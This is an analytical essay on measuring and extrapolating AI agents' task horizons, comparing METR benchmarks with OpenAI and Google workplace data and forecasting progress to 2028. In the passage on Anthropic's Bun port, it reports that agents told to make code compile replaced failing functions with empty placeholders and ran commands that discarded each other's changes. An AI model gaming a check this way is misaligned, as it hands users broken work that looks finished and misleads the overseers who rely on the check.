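Witkin's second objection is that models may have seen the answers. About a third of the tasks in HCAST, the collection that supplied 97 of the original 170 tasks, have public solutions. Memorised answers would lengthen measured horizons and, if newer models had seen more of them, make growth look faster. The size of these effects would depend on how many solutions each model had learned, which can't be determined from Witkin's count of public tasks.

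Witkin also criticises how METR timed people. It recruited mainly through its employees' professional networks, and the 97 tasks had 286 successful attempts, or about three each. It paid people by the hour, which he says rewarded slow work, but it also paid bonuses for success and speed. On a task that took four hours on average, someone earning $80 an hour would get $160 extra for finishing it and another $320 for being the fastest. Spending an extra hour would earn them $80 but could cost them the $320 if they had a chance of being first. The small number of attempts is a better criticism, and ErnestScribbler's results suggest that it affects the horizons much more than the doubling time.

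The people METR timed also had no background in the projects they worked on. A 40-hour horizon is therefore about a week of a newcomer's work, which an experienced employee might finish in a day or two.

*The “Length” of “Horizons”* questions whether length is the right quantity to extrapolate. It argues that a good measure of agency should help explain differences between people, and that Isaac Newton's scientific productivity is hard to attribute to a longer "time horizon" than other people's. This objection matters more as horizons lengthen, because a model that can debug a program for a week can keep track of a long task but may not be able to choose a good research question.

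Naam objects on more practical grounds, comparing the benchmark horizons with records of work inside OpenAI and Google. He finds that agents there complete tasks lasting minutes rather than hours at an 80% success rate.

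## How long are the tasks that agents finish in real research work?

Naam's records come from everyday work, in which researchers give agents whatever needs doing. Most of the detail comes from OpenAI, which published success rates by task length in September and November 2026. In October, its agents completed a little under half of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours and about a third of those that would take four to eight hours. The task lengths METR reports for OpenAI's models are many times longer.

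### How OpenAI counts a success

In September, OpenAI used an AI agent (an "agentic classifier") to judge whether coding agents had succeeded at what researchers asked. OpenAI grouped the tasks by the estimated time "a human would take", but did not specify whether this human already knows the code, which matters a great deal.

The September figures cover only tasks for which the classifier found a clear outcome. Suppose the outcome is unclear in 20 sessions out of 100, and the agent succeeds in 37 of the other 80. The reported rate would be 46%, but the true rate could be from 37% to 57%. OpenAI also dropped data points with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users, which probably affected the longest tasks most. It counted anyone in its research organisation as a "researcher", including people who build infrastructure or manage projects, so many of these tasks are engineering.

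The September report counted successes with human help, and a person intervened in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. The November rates cover only tasks that agents completed on their own. If the two reports otherwise count in the same way, an unassisted rate of 13% in March would mean that agents succeeded on more than 26% of these tasks with or without help. When a person intervenes, it is also unclear what the agent would have done alone. A busy researcher may simply correct a mistake that the agent would have time to notice and recover from on METR's tasks.

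### Progress from March to October

OpenAI reported these unassisted success rates in November:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Applying METR's logistic curve to these success rates gives rough horizons. If we treat the two groups as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours (the geometric midpoints), the 50% horizon rose from about 51 minutes in March to 2 hours 13 minutes in October, doubling every five months. That is only slightly slower than on METR's benchmark. The 80% horizon rose only from about 13 to 16 minutes, because success rates improved more on the longer tasks, which flattened the curve. The 80% figures are less reliable because they extend the curve to tasks much shorter than two hours.

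The same October curve gives a success rate of about 17% on a 24-hour task, or three working days. This is compatible with OpenAI's claim about its research intern, which works under human direction, but agents are unlikely to be able to do most tasks of that length on their own.

Success also depends heavily on the kind of work. The table combines OpenAI's figures with two more from iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

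| Kind of work | Unassisted success rate |
| --- | --- |
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code for the systems that run finished models | 25% |

On the October curve, success would fall from 79% to 25% only if tasks became about 39 times longer. Length may explain part of the difference, since a check on a training run may be quick. But a single horizon for "research" averages over very different abilities. Success rates vary less across broader categories. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives success rates from August to October of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

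Some of the successes may also be worth less than they appear. TechRadar reports that work that seems complete can contain mistakes that take people substantial effort to correct. Even so, 27 of 28 researchers in an OpenAI survey preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career human engineer plus a model from 2024, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). An agent that fails half the time can still be very useful if a researcher can spot the failures and easily try again.

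### Naam's comparison with the benchmark

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam puts the 80% horizon at 16 minutes for OpenAI and nine minutes for Google. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or unsolvable requests and for errors in the tools that agents use.

Naam estimates benchmark horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Among models that METR had tested, the 80% horizon doubled with every five additional points on the index. His estimates are 33 times OpenAI's workplace horizon and 41 times Google's, which implies benchmark horizons of about 8.8 hours and 6.2 hours. Naam also compares the workplace figures with *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress that the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in 2025. He finds that the scenario overestimates the length of real tasks by more than 100 times, though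 he credits the group with warning that benchmark and workplace times could differ considerably.

Google's data come from the release of its Gemini 4 Argon model. According to Naam, Google's chart is very similar to OpenAI's but covers only one period, so it can't show how fast the horizon is growing. The nine minutes also don't show that Google's agents rank below OpenAI's, because Naam adjusted OpenAI's figure upwards. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) concludes from its own assessment that AI had not significantly accelerated AI research from end to end, and that people remained involved even where Google had automated some components. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, thezvi lists this assessment as one of three new ones in the report.

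Naam also claims that the gap is widening. He finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than an extrapolation of METR's chart would predict. The March and October rates also imply slow growth, with the 80% horizon doubling only about every 19 months.

### Expert speed and the 80% curve

METR and OpenAI may be measuring different people's time, which could explain part of the gap. METR times people who are new to a project, and Naam cites an estimate that an expert can be up to ten times faster. If OpenAI's estimates are for a researcher who knows the code, its 16 minutes would be up to 2 hours 40 minutes of a newcomer's time, and the gap would shrink from 33 times to as little as 3.3. If the estimates already assume a newcomer, this difference explains none of the gap.

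The choice of an 80% success rate also widens the gap. According to the reanalysis discussed earlier, METR's 80% horizons may be about ten times too long, whereas OpenAI's rates are averages over real tasks and don't have this problem. Dividing the benchmark estimate by ten would reduce it from 8.8 hours to 53 minutes, again about 3.3 times the workplace figure. Applying both corrections would more than close the gap.

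That problem hardly affects 50% horizons, so they are better to compare. If GPT-6 Astra's reported work-week is a 50% horizon, it is about 18 times the 2 hours 13 minutes from OpenAI's October rates. An expert who is ten times faster would explain all but a factor of 1.8 of that difference, which is less than the factor of 2.3 by which METR's human times could all be wrong.

So differences in measurement could explain a gap as large as Naam's, but not why it would widen, since a constant factor doesn't affect the doubling time.

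### Impossible requests and changing delegation

Ambiguous requests could explain the slower growth. METR checks that its tasks have a solution, but a researcher may ask for something impossible or leave out a fact the agent needs. If 20% of requests were like this, even a perfect agent would succeed on only 80%. As models improved, the 50% horizon would keep rising but the 80% horizon would stall.

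The next table shows how much the result changes if we assume that a fixed share of requests is impossible at every length, remove those requests from OpenAI's rates and fit the curve to the rest.

| Share of impossible requests | 80% horizon in March | 80% horizon in October | Doubling time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |
| 10% | 15 minutes | 26 minutes | 9 months |
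| 20% | 19 minutes | 44 minutes | 6 months |
| 30% | 25 minutes | 78 minutes | 4 months |

At a share of 20% or 30%, most of the apparent slowdown disappears, but 78 minutes is still only about a seventh of 8.8 hours. Naam already makes this kind of adjustment and still gets only 16 minutes, so either he assumes fewer impossible requests or agents do worse on short tasks than this curve predicts. He says the uncertainty doesn't much change his conclusions, but the growth rate at 80% looks too fragile to rely on heavily.

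The tasks that researchers choose to delegate also change. OpenAI said in September that researchers were giving agents longer and higher-level tasks. Longer tasks are counted in a different row of the data, so they don't lower the success rate for short ones. Harder tasks of the same length do lower that rate, which would make progress look slower than it was.

Changes in what researchers delegate can also make progress look faster. OpenAI said that monitoring training runs and giving technical help were among the uses that had grown notably by August, and agents are best at these kinds of work. Suppose researchers delegated only monitoring, at 79% success, and code for running models, at 25%. Raising monitoring's share from 10% to 40% would lift the overall success rate from 30% to 47% without any improvement in the agents. This 17-point increase would equal most of the rise OpenAI measured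 for tasks of two to four hours. According to Infobae, OpenAI warned that changes in delegation may explain part of the improvement. The real effect is probably smaller than in this example, because the mix of tasks within each length is unlikely to have changed so much in seven months.

Researchers' choice of which tasks to delegate is a poor explanation for the size of the gap. Based on the benchmark estimate, agents should succeed on more than 80% of tasks of four to eight hours, but OpenAI measured 35%. To account for that difference, researchers would have to keep delegating tasks that were much harder than usual for their length. They have some reason to delegate difficult tasks, since more than two-thirds of them ran at least four agents at once by mid-October and a failed attempt may take little of their attention. But they also have a reason to keep the most difficult tasks for themselves.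 If they do, agents would do even worse on research as a whole than on the recorded tasks.

The remaining explanation is that workplace tasks really are harder for agents than benchmark tasks of the same length. Lee points out that real tasks often connect to other tasks, that their goals can change during the work, and that people may disagree about whether the result is good. The spread between monitoring and writing code shows that the kind of work can matter as much as a 39-fold difference in length, so the greater difficulty of workplace tasks could also explain the whole gap. It could explain slower growth as well, if developers mainly train models on tasks that a program can check.

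These explanations overlap, and the published rates can't separate them. OpenAI could largely settle the question by timing its researchers on a sample of the tasks and having people new to the code try the same tasks. Until then, two hours of human time at 50% success is a better starting point for unassisted work inside a developer than METR's 40 hours. The difference is just over four doublings, or about 17 months of growth at four months per doubling.

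### Research without a set answer

OpenAI's records contain little about projects that take weeks, or about choosing what to study. High-level planning was a minimal part of what its agents wrote. Researchers who worked on the pretraining of GPT-6 Astra credited people with all of its central ideas, according to Infobae. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some researchers described developing ideas in conversation with OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. One said the main idea came from a person but began to work well only after Codex suggested a change.

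*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, published in AI as Normal Technology, describes a test of agents on longer tasks, run by researchers at Princeton and elsewhere. Researchers with two unpublished AI papers wrote down their main research questions, which they had spent months on. Agents then had six days, thousands of dollars of model credits and computing resources to answer them. The same researchers reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both.

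The agents proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, but quickly abandoned them based on poor or synthetic data. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within the first day and never fundamentally changed course afterwards. When their own AI reviews found problems, they mostly added caveats to their existing findings.

Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them and may have preferred the reviewers' own approach. But the agents didn't fail for lack of time. Both stopped hours before the deadline with more than half of their model credits unspent, although their instructions encouraged them to use the full budget.

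## What task lengths do the target dates imply?

OpenAI has given no task length for its March 2028 system, but the trend in time horizons implies one if it continues until then. The calculation needs a present horizon, a doubling time and the number of months in between:

$$h_{\text{future}} = h_{\text{now}} \times 2^{m/d}$$

Here $m$ is the number of months and $d$ is the doubling time in months. Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours in April 2026, 23 months before the target date. If horizons double every four months, 23 months is 5.75 doublings, which would multiply a 16-hour horizon by about 54, to about 860 hours, or just over five work-months.

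A newer starting value is GPT-6 Astra's horizon of about 40 hours in September 2026, 18 months before March 2028. The table shows the projected 50% horizon in March 2028 from both starting values, using the doubling times found for different periods and task suites.

| Doubling time | From 16 hours in April 2026 | From 40 hours in September 2026 | The newer result in working time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
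| 196 days | 190 hours | 280 hours | 1.7 work-months |
| 131 days | 650 hours | 720 hours | 4.3 work-months |
| 4 months | 860 hours | 910 hours | 5.4 work-months |
| 3.6 months | 1,340 hours | 1,280 hours | 7.7 work-months |
| 89 days | 3,730 hours | 2,830 hours | 1.4 work-years |

Starting from the newer model halves the spread, because differences in growth have less time to accumulate. In the middle rows, the two starting models give nearly the same answer, but this only weakly confirms the projections. The horizon doubled about every 3.8 months from Mythos Preview to Astra, so any projection at close to that rate will give similar results from either model.

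The starting value is also uncertain. Faisal reports the work-week figure second-hand, and ErnestScribbler found that a systematic error in METR's human times could shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3. If horizons double every four months, that error means the March 2028 horizon could be anywhere from 390 to 2,080 hours. The doubling time matters more, since doubling every three months would give a horizon of 2,560 hours, while doubling every seven months would give 240.

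### Higher reliability and ordinary work

A developer that wants to hand over whole projects may need more than a 50% chance of success. Naam puts Mythos Preview's 80% horizon at 4 hours. Dividing 16 hours by the usual factor of four to six gives 2.7 to 4 hours, and the next table starts from 3.1 hours, within that range.

The table's last column starts from work inside OpenAI and assumes a 50% horizon of 2.5 hours, with 17 months to go. The 2.5 hours is a round figure rather than a measurement. The success rates OpenAI published for October 2026 imply a little over two hours, but starting from 2 hours 13 minutes would delay the results by only three weeks at four months per doubling.

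| Doubling time | 80% benchmark horizon in March 2028 | 50% workplace horizon in March 2028 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 196 days | 37 hours | 16 hours |
| 131 days | 130 hours | 39 hours |
| 4 months | 170 hours | 48 hours |
| 3.6 months | 260 hours | 66 hours |
| 89 days | 720 hours | 140 hours |

At four months per doubling, the 80% horizon reaches a work-month. If METR's estimates of that horizon are ten times too long, as one reanalysis estimates, the 80% horizon reaches only two working days. The workplace horizon reaches a little over a work-week. If it kept doubling every five months, as OpenAI's rates from March to October suggest, it would reach only about 26 hours.

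These differences greatly change an agent's chance of completing a large research project, such as one that needs 400 hours of human time (ten work-weeks). With a 50% horizon of 910 hours and an 80% horizon of 170 hours, the chance is about two in three on METR's logistic curve. With a workplace horizon of 48 hours and the same slope as in OpenAI's October rates, it is about one in five. That could still be useful if failures wasted few resources and were obvious, but both are less likely for a ten-week project than for a two-hour one.

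### How fast would growth have to be?

The same formula gives the doubling time needed to reach a chosen length by March 2028:

$$d = \frac{m}{\log_2(h_{\text{target}}/h_{\text{now}})}$$

| Starting point | Work-week (40 hours) | Work-month (167 hours) | Work-year (2,000 hours) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% benchmark horizon, 40 hours | Already reached | 8.7 months | 3.2 months |
| 80% benchmark horizon, 3.1 hours | 6.2 months | 4.0 months | 2.5 months |
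| 50% workplace horizon, 2.5 hours | 4.3 months | 2.8 months | 1.8 months |

Agents could reach a work-month at 50% success on the benchmark with growth slower than at any time since 2019. Even starting from Mythos Preview's 16 hours, a doubling time of 207 days would be enough. A work-year would require a doubling time slightly shorter than METR's latest estimate of 3.6 months. In ordinary work, a work-month by March 2028 would require faster growth than any of METR's published trends, and a work-year would require a doubling about every 54 days.

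### Checking the method on the research intern

OpenAI's earlier target, an AI research intern by September 2026, gives a small test of this method. When OpenAI announced it in October 2025, METR's horizon figure for GPT-5, as of that August, was 2 hours 17 minutes. Extending METR's 196-day doubling time over the 13 months from August to Astra's release would have given a horizon of about 9 hours. The 135-day doubling time that ryan_greenblatt had estimated for 2025 would have given 17 hours. Astra's reported horizon is 40 hours.

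Both extrapolations were too low, the first by more than two doublings. Part of the error came from the change of tasks. METR later raised GPT-5's horizon to 3 hours 34 minutes on its second suite, and extrapolating the 135-day trend from that figure gives 27 hours. A projection over 18 months could easily be wrong by at least as much.

The test gives less support for inferring task lengths from targets. If "a few days" of work means 24 hours, the intern would have looked roughly achievable on time under the 135-day trend, and OpenAI did declare the target met. Yet a month later, the 50% horizon for unassisted work at OpenAI was only about one-eleventh of 24 hours. Both are possible because OpenAI defines the intern loosely and allows for human direction.

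OpenAI could judge the 2028 system by a similarly lenient standard. A system meant for 400-hour projects would then need an unassisted workplace horizon of only about 37 hours, which it would reach in time at any of the doubling times above except 196 days. One case isn't enough to show how OpenAI will judge its next target, but a company can meet such a target well before its agents can do the work reliably without help.

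### Evidence that growth could be faster

The strongest recent evidence for faster growth comes from inside Anthropic. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks there and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

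Their main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to passages thezvi quotes, scores on this index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The data include three unreleased models. Adding the newest internal results raised the estimate from 1.7, which Anthropic had reported when it released Haiku 5.5.

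METR was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause. Its best guess was that AI's help with research accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. The timing fits, since Rodriguez notes that the acceleration came around when Claude became able to write code on its own for hours. Most of the other evidence for the 80% is not public, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. METR also had about 15 staff interviews and informal polls in which employees said the latest model made them up to 12 times as fast. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because employees had put little effort into their answers and a company doesn't speed up as much as its individual employees do.

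Anthropic has largely accepted the conclusion. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), its co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that he agreed with many of METR's conclusions and that AI was speeding up the company's research, but that it was "hard to say exactly how much". Rodriguez adds that the company reported in its latest stock-market filing that it had crossed its own threshold of two years' progress in one year. Neither statement lets outsiders check the redacted evidence.

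The philosopher Toby Ord attributes part of the acceleration in the public evidence to Mythos's much larger training run, since a larger run usually brings a one-off jump in ability. Allowing for this reduces the acceleration from 1.9 times to 1.4. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied that the index scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the main one that Anthropic had not redacted. That is a fair answer to the claim that METR was careless, but readers can't check the redacted evidence.

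METR itself warned that growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the later acceleration. Naam thinks Anthropic was partly catching up with its competitors, and he cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration. Their finding can be compatible with METR's finding about training computation, since a company can also spend more on staff, experiments and running its agents.

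Naam's rule of thumb, five index points per doubling of the task horizon, can convert the index into task lengths. If it holds, growing 1.9 times as fast on the index means dividing the doubling time by 1.9. With Greenblatt's doubling times of 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for 2025, Anthropic's present pace would be a doubling every 71 to 97 days. That supports the 89-day row in the first table, which leads to 1.4 work-years. Ord's factor of 1.4 gives 96 to 132 days, a range that includes METR's latest measurement for public models, 110 days.

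Figures for other developers suggest a smaller change. OpenAI's internal version of the index rose by 16.4 points a year from August 2025, compared with 14 points a year since late 2024 for Epoch AI's, according to iXBT. By the same rule of thumb, the horizon would double every 3.7 months at OpenAI's rate and every 4.3 months at Epoch AI's. OpenAI set the March 2028 target, so its pace is more relevant than Anthropic's. Halving METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months because of the investigation would also count some of the speed-up twice, since much of the acceleration at Anthropic had already happened when METR made that measurement.

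Growth could keep speeding up. METR saw no evidence of major bottlenecks in algorithms, computation or data over the next 12 months, but it was not confident, because its assessment had changed several times as it learned more. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) divides the feedback loop into three steps: better models supply more research labour, more labour increases total research effort, and more effort produces better models. He found the evidence strongest for the first step. A doubling of speed without faster growth in computation counts against the view that computation strictly limits research, but he thinks computation could still become a bottleneck later.

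### Do doublings get easier?

Horizon growth could also speed up because doubling a task's length may require fewer new skills when the task is already long. An agent that can plan a two-month project, keep good notes and correct its own mistakes may need little more to complete a four-month project, whereas going from two-minute to four-minute tasks might require entirely new abilities. A trend in which each doubling takes less time than the last is called superexponential.

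Small reductions in doubling time can greatly lengthen the projected horizon. Suppose the next doubling from Astra's 40 hours takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. There would be 5.7 doublings by March 2028, instead of 4.5 at a constant four months each, and the horizon would be about 2,000 hours, or one work-year. Infinitely many doublings would take only 40 months in total, so the formula would give an infinite horizon at the start of 2030. A measured horizon can't be infinite, but the result could describe agents for which task length was no longer an obstacle.

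The AI Futures Project uses this possibility in its forecasts. One of its milestones is the automated coder, an AI so valuable to a leading developer that it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo had cut his median estimate of the 80% horizon this requires from three years to one because he found Claude Opus 4.6 so impressive. He estimated the current doubling time at four months, and Eli Lifland estimated it at 4.5 months.

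If the 80% horizon kept doubling every four months, it would reach 170 hours in March 2028 and one year, which is 12 times as long, around May 2029. It would reach three years about six months after that. Kokotajlo's median date for the automated coder was mid-2028. To grow from 3.1 hours in April 2026 to one year by then, the 80% horizon would have to double every 2.8 months on average, so his date depends on growth speeding up from his own estimate of the current rate.

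By August, the group was less confident in any such requirement. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote that it was unclear what horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They also noted that people disagree strongly about whether the trend is superexponential, which can lead to vastly different predictions. They now prefer to extrapolate how much faster AI makes a developer's engineers. They measure the gain as the speedup minus one, so engineers who work twice as fast with AI have a gain of one, and doubling that gain makes them three times as fast, then five. They estimate how long each doubling takes and project the gain forward until it reaches the level expected of an automated coder.

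*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives the group's newest forecasts, which followed METR's investigation. The group expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if there is no substantial deliberate slowdown. At roughly this level, a company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. In August Kokotajlo, the group's most bullish member, had given such an AI only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The group also calculates that METR's estimates imply a speed-up from AI of about 1.7 times, five months ahead of its *AI 2027* scenario.

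This forecast is far more aggressive than the extrapolations above. At four months per doubling, the 80% benchmark horizon would be only about 100 hours at the end of 2027. For the forecast to hold, either growth must be much faster than that, or a superhuman researcher must be possible without a very long measured horizon. The forecast also has a system more capable than OpenAI's supervised researcher arriving at least two months before OpenAI's own target date. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi thinks the update goes in the right direction but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Davidson was also less convinced than the group that progress would keep accelerating once AI had automated AI research.

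### Reasons for slower growth

Part of the recent growth may depend on an increase in reinforcement learning that developers can't sustain. Suppose a developer spends 100 units of computation on pretraining and one on reinforcement learning. Increasing reinforcement learning tenfold raises the total from 101 units to 110, or by 9%. A second tenfold increase raises it to 200, and a third raises it to 1,100, which is 5.5 times as much. Once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of the computation, it can't grow much faster than the total.

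Earlier scale-ups also brought smaller gains than some people thought possible. In August 2025, Greenblatt wrote that there had been reasonably compelling arguments for a year of very fast progress, in which greatly expanded reinforcement learning might already have produced an eight-hour horizon. GPT-5 reached a little over two hours. He concluded that progress had sped up somewhat, but without very large jumps.

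His later forecast was wrong in the other direction. He expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to thezvi, and called METR's report a major reason to expect superintelligence sooner. The horizon data show no slowdown either, which is partly why METR declined to fit a curve that levels off. Small differences in the data would also give very different ceilings. But a trend can look exponential until shortly before a constraint takes effect, so the lack of a slowdown so far is only moderate evidence about 2027.

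Task horizons on the benchmark would still become long if growth slowed gradually. If the next doubling took four months and each later one took 10% longer than the one before, there would be 3.9 doublings by March 2028, and Astra's benchmark horizon would grow from 40 hours to about 600, or three and a half work-months. With the same slowdown, the workplace horizon would grow from 2.5 hours to about 33, less than a work-week.

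## How long does an agent run to do a day or a month of human work?

These projections are in human time. To plan a training or evaluation run, a developer needs the running time, which has two main parts:

$$T = \frac{N}{s} + W$$

Here $T$ is the running time, $N$ is the number of tokens the agent generates, $s$ is the number it generates per second, and $W$ is the time it spends waiting for tools and experiments. An agent that writes 5 million tokens at 80 per second takes 62,500 seconds, or about 17 hours. If it also has to sit idle during a 12-hour training run, the episode lasts about 29 hours.

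Doubling the generation speed would shorten this episode by only 30%, to about 21 hours, because the training run would still take 12 hours unless it had more processors.

### Why research speeds up less than programming

Suppose waiting for experiments takes up a share $w$ of a person's time on a task, and an agent does everything else $k$ times as fast. The whole task then speeds up by a factor of

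$$\frac{1}{(1-w)/k + w}$$

Waits that an agent can't shorten limit how much time it can save, a relationship computer scientists call Amdahl's law. If an agent works five times as fast as a person, it finishes a task that involves no waiting five times as fast. If the person spends a quarter of the time waiting, the agent is only 2.5 times as fast overall, and if the person spends half the time waiting, it is 1.7 times as fast. When half the time is waiting, even an infinitely fast agent would only halve the total.

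An agent can take longer to complete a research task than the task's human time, because it has to wait for experiments to finish. If a person works for four hours, starts a 12-hour experiment in the evening and works for another four hours the next day, the human time is eight hours, but the person takes about 20 hours from start to finish. An agent that does the eight hours of work in three still has to wait 12 hours for the experiment, so it takes 15 hours, only about a quarter less than the person.

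The same effect might help explain why Anthropic's employees reported a 12-fold gain in productivity while the company's overall progress only doubled in speed. The 12-fold figure was double what employees had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express. If 45% of the research process did not speed up at all, a 12-fold gain on the rest would make the whole process twice as fast. Raising that gain from sixfold to 12-fold would make the whole process only 9% faster. This is an illustration, since the polls are weak evidence and METR did not attribute the difference to experiments.

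### Measured running times

METR does not publish exact running times, but its description of an evaluation suggests that an agent spends at most about a day on a task, even one that takes a person 30 hours. METR makes six attempts at each task, about 1,000 runs in all, and says all of them together should in theory take about a day. Some of those runs fail or reach METR's limits on tokens and time, so the one-day figure doesn't show how long a successful run takes.

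METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) measured how long people actively worked while using AI, rather than how long the agents ran. In this pilot, METR randomly assigned participants to Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and gave them eight active hours to speed up a fine-tuning script, a program that trains an existing model further. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 active hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight. The running time could have shrunk by a larger or smaller amount, depending on how long agents and scripts ran while nobody was working.

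OpenAI reports its agents' running time as a total. It counts eight hours of continuous work by an agent as one agent workday, and iXBT reports that agent workdays per researcher rose from 0.5 to 5.7 a day. The higher figure equals about 46 hours of running time every 24 hours, which requires more than one agent running at once. More than a tenth of researchers ran at least 16 at once. The total could consist of a few long episodes or hundreds of short ones.

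Other reports of long runs are hard to convert into human work time because they lack either a human time or a successful result. Anthropic claims that Claude worked alone for more than 30 hours, but it did not report a timed human attempt at the same task. The six-day test on two unpublished AI papers had a human comparison, but the agents' papers failed review.

### The port of Bun

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) is the most detailed record of a long run. Jarred Sumner created Bun, a tool that runs JavaScript programs, and works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025. In May 2026 he used a pre-release version of Fable 5 to translate Bun's 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig to Rust, which took 11 days.

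He first spent about three hours working out translation rules with the model, which wrote them down in a guide. After a trial on three of the 1,448 files, he set up about 50 workflows during the project. Each was a loop that assigned work to agents. Typically one agent made a change, two others looked for faults in it, and another applied the corrections. At most, 64 agents ran at once.

Writing the code took only about two of the 11 days, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* Agents wrote up to 1,300 lines a minute in this stage, but none of the code worked yet. Fixing about 16,000 compiler errors, which prevent code from being turned into a working program, took about 12 more hours. Most of the remaining eight and a half days went into getting the program to run, making it pass its tests on six platforms and cleaning up the code.

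The token count also suggests that the agents spent a lot of time waiting. They generated 690 million tokens in 264 hours, or about 730 per second. If each agent wrote 80 tokens per second, nine agents writing continuously would produce that many. With up to 64 agents available, many must have been idle, reading, or waiting for the machine. Sumner reports that one slow search command could freeze the disk for minutes, and that the machine ran out of disk space and crashed several times.

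Sumner estimates that the port would have taken three engineers who knew the code well about a year. That is about 6,000 hours of human time, or 23 times the running time. Most of this ratio comes from running agents in parallel. A single agent at 80 tokens per second would have needed 100 days, or 2,400 hours, to write the same number of tokens, which would reduce the ratio to 2.5. The human time is an estimate by an employee of the model's developer, and nobody timed engineers on the task.

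Sumner monitored the agents for most of the 11 days and changed their instructions when something went wrong. For example, when he asked for code that compiled, they replaced functions that had errors with empty placeholders. Without him, the run might have ended sooner with a program that compiled but didn't work. Bun also had a test suite with about a million checks, which worked equally well for the new version because the tests were in a third language. Few research projects start with such a thorough definition of success. Even with these tests, Sumner later found 19 faults that the port had introduced, all of which he says are now fixed.

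### A day, a week and a month

The Bun figures give a rough rate of 115,000 generated tokens per hour of human time. At this rate, the 5 million tokens in the first example correspond to 43 hours of human time, just over a work-week. The table below applies the same rate to one agent working alone and generating 80 tokens per second. The research columns add one 12-hour experiment for every 40 hours of human time, on the assumption that the agent waits for each experiment to finish.

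| Human time | Programming | Research | Research, with tokens generated ten times as fast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Working day (8 hours) | 3.2 hours | 5.6 hours | 2.7 hours |
| Work-week (40 hours) | 16 hours | 28 hours | 14 hours |
| Work-month (167 hours) | 2.8 days | 4.9 days | 2.4 days |
| 910 hours | 15 days | 27 days | 13 days |

The last row shows the benchmark horizon projected for March 2028 if horizons double every four months. The matching workplace horizon is 48 hours, and a research task of that length would take an agent about 34 hours to run. Increasing generation speed tenfold only halves the running times for research, because the experiments take as long as before.

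The token rate is the weakest assumption. Bun's count includes the reviewers' tokens, so an agent whose work was not checked might use fewer. Research could take many more tokens, because a researcher has to try ideas that fail, while the Bun agents were translating an existing program.

Token use may also grow faster than human time as tasks get longer. METR has proposed an "expenditure horizon", which The Decoder describes as the budget at which an agent and a person achieve the same improvement for the same money. The agent is cheaper only below that budget. If agents' progress slows sooner than people's as spending rises, a task ten times as long could need more than ten times as many tokens. The first results, from a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, were "underwhelming" according to The Decoder, which adds that newer models could change this.

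### When parallel agents help

Parallel agents can shorten the part of the work that divides into independent pieces. In the 29-hour example, suppose 1 million of the 5 million tokens go to planning and combining the results, which must be done in sequence. Four agents split the other 4 million equally. The sequential part takes 3.5 hours, the shared part takes another 3.5, and the experiment takes 12, so the total is 19 hours. With unlimited agents, the total would still be 15.5 hours.

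Experiments can run in parallel too, if there are enough processors. Three 12-hour tests of separate ideas then take 12 hours in total, but if each test depends on the result of the one before, they take 36 hours however many agents are available.

The port of Bun had both kinds of work. Agents could translate separate files at the same time, but they couldn't compile the whole program until the files existed, or run the tests until it compiled. About two minutes into the first full run, agents began using commands that set aside or discarded one another's changes. Giving every agent its own copy of the project would have filled the disk, so Sumner made four copies with 16 agents each. He also banned those commands, along with slow ones.

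The translation was divided into files, so much of it counts as many short tasks under METR's rule that a long task can't split trivially into independent pieces. Fixing the assembled program was closer to one long task, because repairs could reveal new faults. The port is therefore good evidence that agents can complete a very large amount of work in 11 days, but not that they have a 6,000-hour horizon.

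### Compaction and restarts

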